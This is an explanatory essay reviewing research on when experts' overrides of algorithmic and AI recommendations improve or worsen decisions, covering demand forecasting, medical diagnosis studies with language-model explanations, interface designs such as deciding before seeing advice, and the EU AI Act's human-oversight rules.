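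Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and concluded that planners made too many adjustments. The fuller analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), found that large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often damaged it. Upward adjustments were also much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction.

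The size of a change probably matters because it reflects the reason for it. A planner who cuts a forecast from 1,000 to 700 may have heard that a customer has cancelled an order for 300. One who raises it from 1,000 to 1,020 is less likely to know of something that would add exactly 20 units, and may just want to have done something. Information alone doesn't explain the difference between upward and downward changes as easily, because planners hear both good and bad news. Hope and sales targets, however, only push forecasts upwards. Fildes and colleagues also see the pattern as a sign of a general bias towards optimism.

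Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) found the same pattern in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, particularly large ones, usually helped, while upward ones were more likely to do harm. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners effectively used information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly predictive of future sales.

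Having private information wasn't enough for these planners, and the experiments in *Information use in supply chain forecasting* suggest why. Participants forecast sales of products on promotion, given a baseline forecast, the average increase from promotions and some further information about the promotion. They misinterpreted the further information, and it distracted them from the average. Suppose the baseline is 1,000 units and promotions usually add 40 per cent. The obvious forecast is 1,400, but a planner who reads an enthusiastic note from the sales team might enter 1,700.

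A company can correct for such habits afterwards. Fildes and colleagues report that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted forecasts made them more accurate. As a hypothetical example, if only half of each upward adjustment has usually turned out to be justified, the company could halve the next one before placing an order, which would remove the usual optimism while still using the planner's information.

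Weather forecasters are the usual example of experts who improve a computer's predictions. They start from the output of a physical model and change it where they know the model goes wrong. For instance, a model may treat a valley and the hill above it as a single grid square, and so predict too high a temperature for the valley on still, clear nights. A forecaster who has worked in the area for years knows how much to lower the prediction.

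The forecaster also learns the next day whether the correction was right, hundreds of times a year. A planner usually waits for the month's sales, which a price change or a late delivery may have distorted. Fast, clear feedback is a natural explanation for the weather forecasters' success, but so could be their training in physics and their familiarity with a particular model's faults. Their advantage should shrink as models improve, because a finer grid can represent the valley and the hill separately.

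### Is the combination better than either alone?

These cases compare an overridden algorithm with an algorithm left alone. A fuller test also measures how well the expert would have done without the algorithm. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. They use *human augmentation* for a combination that does better than the person alone, and *human–AI synergy* for one that does better than either alone.

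Because the experiments used different measures, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores). If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
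| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating something open-ended | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

On average, people did better with AI than alone, but the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The most important distinction is whether that was the person or the AI. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and made the final decision, so someone who always accepted the output would have matched the AI exactly. Where the AI was better alone and the combination did worse than it, people's overrides must have done more harm than good.

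In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each task. Overrides lowered that accuracy when people alone did worse than the AI and raised it when they did better. Participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so in every 100 cases their overrides spoiled four more answers than they corrected. Participants who classified pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so in every 100 cases their overrides corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled.

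Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. The bird and review results fit this explanation, but it is a hypothesis, since the experiments seldom measured this skill separately. The AI's accuracy may also matter in itself, because overriding a system that rarely errs is less likely to correct a mistake.

The standard for synergy is also slightly too strict. Suppose a person and an AI are both right 70 per cent of the time in the long run, but by chance score 68 and 73 in an experiment. A combination that really is right 71 per cent of the time would count as a two-point loss, because it is compared with the higher score. This could exaggerate the average loss, particularly in small experiments, but it can't easily explain the large difference between tasks where the person was better and tasks where the AI was.

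The result for creative tasks is less certain. It rests on 34 measurements, about a tenth of the total, and the gain could be zero, although the difference from decision tasks is statistically significant. Overriding also works differently in creative tasks because a person can keep the useful parts of a draft and rewrite the rest, which isn't possible when the only options are "admit" and "reject".

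MIT Sloan (2024) described the paper as the first large meta-analysis of the question. Its experiments had all appeared by mid-2023, so it is poor evidence about today's language models. There was also very large variation around the averages, much of which the researchers could not explain.

The later experiments described in earlier sections mostly fit the pattern. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were worse than the algorithm at ranking defendants, and the judges' overrides made its decisions worse. The spare-parts merchants improved their software's decisions, but the experiment had no group of merchants working without the software, so it can't show synergy in the strict sense.

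### Doctors with and without the algorithm

In medicine, too, experts working with an algorithm often do worse than the algorithm alone, as the physicians judging heart sounds did before their system got worse.

Doctors' judgments can still add useful information. For both the Stanford chest X-rays and the organ transplants described earlier, a statistical combination of the experts' and the algorithm's predictions beat the algorithm alone. Combining the radiologists' judgments with the AI's by formula also worked better than letting the radiologists decide how far to follow the AI.

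The emergency doctors who treated internal bleeding also knew things that the risk score missed, yet they made fewer correct decisions than they would have by following its official cut-off. They admitted nearly everyone, which a doctor might defend if they think sending a sick patient home is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.

None of these experiments tested doctors working with a current language model, which can read the notes, answer questions and give reasons for its diagnosis. Questioning the model about a doubtful diagnosis might help doctors make better-informed overrides. But the model can also give a convincing reason for a wrong answer, as GPT-4 seems to have done for the screeners at MIT Solve. Results from X-ray software and risk scores can't show which effect is larger.

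### Which conditions were tested?

Four conditions recur in the cases where overriding helped, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Best evidence | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| The expert has private information | Profits on new car parts | The gain was tested; its cause is inferred |
| The algorithm is weak or out of date | Gains where people were better than the AI alone | Mostly inferred from comparing different tasks |
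| The expert overrides selectively | Merchants' gains on high-margin parts | Inferred; nobody limited overrides to those parts |
| The expert gets quick feedback | Weather forecasting | Inferred |

Private information and a weak algorithm are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. A new part has no sales history, and it is also the kind of part suppliers have news about. A later experiment by Kesavan and colleagues partly tests whether information from suppliers explains the gains. If it does, merchants should have helped more with parts from large suppliers, which presumably have more information. Profits did rise more for those parts, but forecast accuracy improved about as much for parts from small suppliers. Merchants may have known which mistakes were expensive on large suppliers' parts without being better at predicting their sales.

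A retailer could test the effect of private information separately from that of the algorithm's quality by giving some buyers a supplier's sales data and withholding it from others, while both groups used the same algorithm. Researchers have come closer to testing the algorithm's quality on its own. Dell'Acqua varied the quality of the algorithm that recruiters used, but he was studying their effort, and they had no private information to add.

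No experiment here tested an outdated model. FM magazine notes that predictive models are slow to reflect changing conditions, so an expert who notices a change early should have an advantage until the next update. But an expert used to correcting the old model may keep making the same corrections after the update has made them unnecessary.

Selective use is the easiest condition to test. The spare-parts chain could let merchants adjust only the 30% of parts with the highest margins in some regions and all parts in others. This rule would be imperfect because it selects the parts on which a good adjustment is worth most, rather than the parts the merchant knows most about. Merchants would still need to use their discretion well on the parts they could adjust.

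Feedback has the weakest support of the four. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the hiring managers they studied generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had less chance to learn from mistakes. That may be why the exceptions went badly, but the study has no comparison group of managers who did supervise their hires. The physicians who treated an invented disease got feedback after every patient and still believed a meaningless label. Their feedback was less direct than that of a weather forecaster, who can compare the model's predicted temperature with the thermometer reading and learn whether the correction itself was right.

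## Can the way advice is given lead to better overrides?

An organisation often can't choose what its experts know or how good its algorithm is, but it can choose how to present the advice. It can give reasons for the advice, ask experts for a decision before showing it, or show it in only some cases. Any of these might lead to more corrective overrides, but also to more mistaken ones, meaning overrides of recommendations that were right. Making experts more sceptical of all advice will increase both kinds, and making them more trusting will reduce both. A better design has to increase corrective overrides or reduce mistaken ones without worsening the other.

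### Explanations and agreement

Researchers expected explanations to improve overrides by exposing bad reasoning. If software recommends refusing a loan and gives the reason as no income, a loan officer who has seen the applicant's payslips knows to override the recommendation. If the reason is sound, the officer has grounds to accept it. Explanations should therefore make people agree more with right recommendations and less with wrong ones.

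Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this on 320 people recruited online. Participants read a table of facts and predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They all saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that was right about 70 per cent of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

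Accuracy was similar in all four groups. People agreed with the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, so participants who saw explanations seem to have made fewer corrective overrides.

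Explanations can leave accuracy almost unchanged, even when the AI is usually right, if they raise agreement with its wrong predictions more than with its right ones. If the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and explanations raise agreement by 2 percentage points when it is right and 5 points when it is wrong, people make 1.4 more correct decisions in the 70 cases and 1.5 fewer in the other 30.

These participants had the same facts as the AI and no training in the task, so they had little to check an explanation against. Simply having one may have reassured them. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report that explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy, and that the presence of text mattered more than its content. But they used language models in place of human readers, so their results only suggest how people might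 respond.

### Laypeople and physicians judging skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 623 laypeople tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles in 12 photographs. An image-recognition model gave each person ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. Some people saw only the model's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the published version.

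The table shows how far the advice changed laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What they saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map as well | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images as well | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation as well | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every format that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered correctly when the AI was wrong had made a corrective override. Compared with a bare prediction, a written explanation reduced mistaken overrides by 4.8 points and corrective overrides by 6.5 points.

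Written explanations still produced the largest overall gain, because the AI was right five times in six. If people responded the same way to a worse AI, the explanations would stop helping once its accuracy fell below about 58 per cent. The overall differences between formats could be due to chance, but written explanations did more damage when the AI was wrong, and that difference was statistically significant.

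The study also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease themselves. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. With AI, accuracy rose by about 21 points. Wrong AI predictions barely changed accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

That conclusion is too strong. Physicians who are right about one time in nine have few correct diagnoses for bad advice to change. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but accuracy stays the same.

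A comparison with 320 medical students has a similar weakness. The researchers found that more students than physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was. But a student who ignored the AI and couldn't diagnose the difficult images alone could also count as deferential, so the measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Training probably helps, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, says more cautiously that the effect of explanations fades sharply with training but doesn't disappear.

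Written explanations didn't make the physicians more accurate than the prediction alone did. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with explanations and 25.8 points with only the prediction, a difference that could be due to chance. But physicians who read the explanations had a better sense of when they were right than they did without AI. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A clinic could use that confidence to decide which patients need a second opinion.

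### Step-by-step reasoning against a list

The most favourable result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, each with a short history and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis as a short answer, as the first item in a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or at the end of step-by-step reasoning.

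Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group, 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short answer, and 9.7 points more often than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

But the format also changed the quality of the advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75 per cent when it gave a short answer and 65 per cent when it made a list. Someone who accepted every diagnosis would have done best with the step-by-step version. The step-by-step format's advantage remained after the researchers adjusted statistically for these differences in accuracy, but disappeared when they looked only at cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong. That restriction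 left out many of the cases where the advice could make a difference.

The share of diagnoses that matched GPT-4's is a better guide to whether the reasoning led to better overrides:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
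| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists overrode the step-by-step version in about 70 per cent of cases, the same rate as for the short answer, so the reasoning didn't help them catch more errors. It may have led to fewer mistaken overrides, since they accepted correct diagnoses at least as often as with the short answer, but that would be a different improvement from the one the researchers describe.

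Radiologists also accepted 94 per cent of the correct diagnoses that came with faulty step-by-step reasoning, slightly more than when the reasoning was sound. If they had used the reasoning to check the diagnosis, the faults should have made them doubt it. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning.

The list did much worse. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still followed it in most cases, although the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list seem complete, so readers stop looking for others. That could explain the errors when none of the five was right, but not why radiologists chose a wrong diagnosis when the right one was listed. Each format was also wrong on a different small set of cases, so differences between the cases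 may explain some of the gap.

### Sources that a doctor can read

An explanation is easier to check if it cites evidence the reader can open. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering a question about skin disease, and displays its sources. Their experiment used answers from Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta.

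Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answers and sources. They judged whether each source supported the system's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

The researchers then looked at questions on which either the physician or the system was right at first, but not both. Turning their figures into overrides gives:

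| | Physician found a supporting source | Physician found none |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right: mistaken overrides | 28 of 121 (23%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Answer wrong: corrective overrides | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians overrode an answer much less often when they thought a source supported it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues treat the low rate of corrective overrides as a safety risk, because most physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong one that came with a plausible source.

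It was reasonable for physicians to pay attention to sources, but they gave too much weight to their own first answers. In these disagreements, answers with a supporting source were right in 121 of 144 cases, and answers without one were right in 50 of 75. Physicians overrode 92 answers, but only 31 of those overrides corrected an error, so they would have done better on these questions by accepting every answer.

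The physicians' judgments also weren't randomised. Someone who already finds an answer convincing may be more likely to say a source supports it. To find out whether citations themselves affect overrides, researchers would have to show the same answer with its sources to some physicians and without them to others.

### When can a reader check an explanation?

An explanation helps someone catch an error if it contains a claim they can recognise as false or a step they can see doesn't follow. The explanation for a wrong recommendation may contain neither. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one model made the predictions and GPT-4V then wrote arguments for them, whether they were right or wrong. A good argument was therefore little evidence that a prediction was right.

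One photograph showed an unusual but harmless mole that the AI had called melanoma. The explanation mentioned the mole's border, its colour and the mismatch between its two halves. A layperson could find these features in the picture, at least in part, but couldn't judge whether they made cancer more likely. An experienced dermatologist could, because they have seen many odd-looking moles that were harmless.

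Confirming an observation therefore doesn't confirm the conclusion. Citations have the same limitation, because a system can cite a guideline accurately even when the guideline doesn't apply to the patient. At MIT Solve, the written reasons influenced screeners most on matters of opinion, where they had nothing firm to check either the facts or the conclusion against.

MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* points to the same divide between physicians and laypeople. A simple test before deployment would be to have the model write the best case for the opposite recommendation and show it to a separate group of users. If that group finds it as convincing as other users find the original, the explanations don't help users tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

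### Deciding before seeing the advice

If advice takes over people's thinking, one possible remedy is to make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach, called *cognitive forcing*, on 199 people. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

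Less over-reliance means more corrective overrides, but a better design must also keep people from overriding good advice. People who have committed to an answer may defend it even when the advice is right. Spitzer and colleagues mention research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first idea, but hardly helped afterwards.

Xu and colleagues compared the two orders. Half of their participants judged each image alone and then again with the AI. The other half judged it with the AI and then reconsidered with the AI's output hidden. Final accuracy was about the same for both orders, among both laypeople and physicians. The margin of error for physicians was about plus or minus seven percentage points, so the order could still have moderately helped or hurt their accuracy.

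The researchers nevertheless recommend deciding first, partly because people who saw the AI's advice first were more likely to defer to it. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher. But the researchers had divided 153 physicians into eight groups of about 19, so this difference amounts to three or four people. Among laypeople, the average increase of 8.4 points was not statistically significant after adjusting for other differences. Deciding first also did not help the physicians who classified heart sounds with a deteriorating system.

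A hospital might still want its doctors to record some decisions before they see the algorithm's recommendation, so that it can measure how much they rely on the advice. To save doctors' time, it could ask for these first decisions in only a random tenth of cases.

### Showing advice in only some cases

Explanations and cognitive forcing are applied in the same way to every case, but the amount of help can also vary from case to case. Suppose an AI system is right 90 per cent of the time when it is confident and 55 per cent when it isn't, while people working alone are right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds of case. If the two kinds are equally common, someone who accepts all the system's advice will be right 72.5 per cent of the time. If the system gives advice only when it is confident, and the person decides the remaining cases alone, that rises to 80 per cent.

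Buçinca, Gajos and Malaya went further by training a program to learn when to help. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that bring better results. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *AI Recommendations*, the program chose whether to show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. It based this choice on the person's skill, how much they enjoyed effortful thinking and the AI's confidence.

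In two online experiments, 316 and 964 participants chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Those helped by software trained to maximise accuracy made better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, which few of the designs in this section have achieved.

The gain in accuracy is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how overriding changed. People can't override a recommendation they never see, so withholding one can turn a potential mistake into an unaided decision. For designs that withhold some recommendations, the number of correct decisions is a better measure than the number of corrective overrides.

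Training the method also requires knowing which decisions were right. That is easy with fictitious patients, but a court or an employer would face the problem of selective labels. The researchers also trained a version to help people learn the task instead of maximising immediate accuracy. An employer would have to choose between these aims, since withholding an answer might help a new caseworker learn but lead to a worse decision in the current case.

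### Choosing recommendations by their effect

In their 2024 paper on human–AI complementarity, McLaughlin and Spiess propose a theory of which recommendations to show. They consider what a person would decide without a recommendation and how seeing it would change that decision, whereas most designers consider how accurate the recommendation is. They assume that people respond in a consistent direction, so that a recommendation to hire never makes a manager less likely to hire.

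In a hypothetical example, an algorithm recommends hiring everyone in three groups of 100 applicants. Without the recommendation, the manager would reject some of them. After seeing "hire", the manager hires half of the good applicants and half of the bad applicants they would have rejected.

| Group | Good applicants | Manager alone would reject | Correct decisions alone | Correct decisions with "hire" shown |
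|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 good, 30 bad | 80 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 30 good, 10 bad | 60 | 70 |
| C | 95 | 4 good, 2 bad | 93 | 94 |

In group A, the recommendation changes 20 decisions. The manager hires 5 more good applicants and 15 more bad ones, so 10 fewer decisions are correct. The recommendation is right for 60 of the 100 applicants, but for only a quarter of those the manager would have rejected, because the manager has private information about this group. In group B, three-quarters of the rejections are mistakes, so the same change leads to 10 more correct decisions.

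Working alone, the manager makes 233 correct decisions out of 300. Showing the manager every recommendation raises the total to 234, and hiring everyone, as the algorithm recommends, gives 235. If the manager sees recommendations only for groups B and C, the total is 244. The gain over showing every recommendation comes entirely from group A, where the manager now decides without advice.

The example also shows why the algorithm's most reliable recommendations may not be the most useful. Its advice on group C is right 95 per cent of the time but adds only one correct decision, because the manager would have hired most of those applicants anyway.

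To use the method, an organisation has to learn how people respond to recommendations. It could show them for a random half of cases and compare the decisions with those in the other half. It also needs the outcomes of rejected applicants, which employers seldom have. McLaughlin and Spiess demonstrated the method in an online experiment that simulated hiring, where researchers can know which candidates are good.

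People may also change their behaviour once the system is in use. A manager who notices that some applicants have no recommendation may take this as a sign of doubt and reject more of them. The organisation would then have to measure managers' responses again. Withholding some recommendations would also reduce the fear of blame described earlier.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of human overseers

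Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education, credit, welfare and criminal justice, and AI in some medical devices. The system's provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

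- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces at a distance, Article 14 generally requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

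These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them shortly before then. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Authority to override is the easiest of these requirements to meet, and experts already use it freely. Noticing malfunctions is much harder, as the studies of heart sounds and of Allegheny's faulty scores suggest.

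Interpreting the output correctly depends on the person as well as the system. The written explanations in the skin study gave laypeople more to interpret and misled them more when the AI was wrong. Awareness of automation bias probably helps somewhat, but a warning to be careful doesn't help people identify which recommendations to reject. Someone who responds by overriding more recommendations indiscriminately will also make more mistaken overrides.

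AlphaGalileo reports Buçinca's view that laws such as the Act assume that adding a person will reduce errors, but that it may not unless someone designs how the person and the AI work together. Article 14 addresses design by requiring suitable tools and interfaces, but an interface can let people understand and override a system without improving their overrides.

A provider could find out by testing the system, along with the way it gives advice, before selling it. The provider would give trained users cases with known answers, including some the system gets wrong, and count correct and mistaken overrides. A control group working without the system would show whether people still knew enough to correct it. A hospital could repeat the test after each major update.
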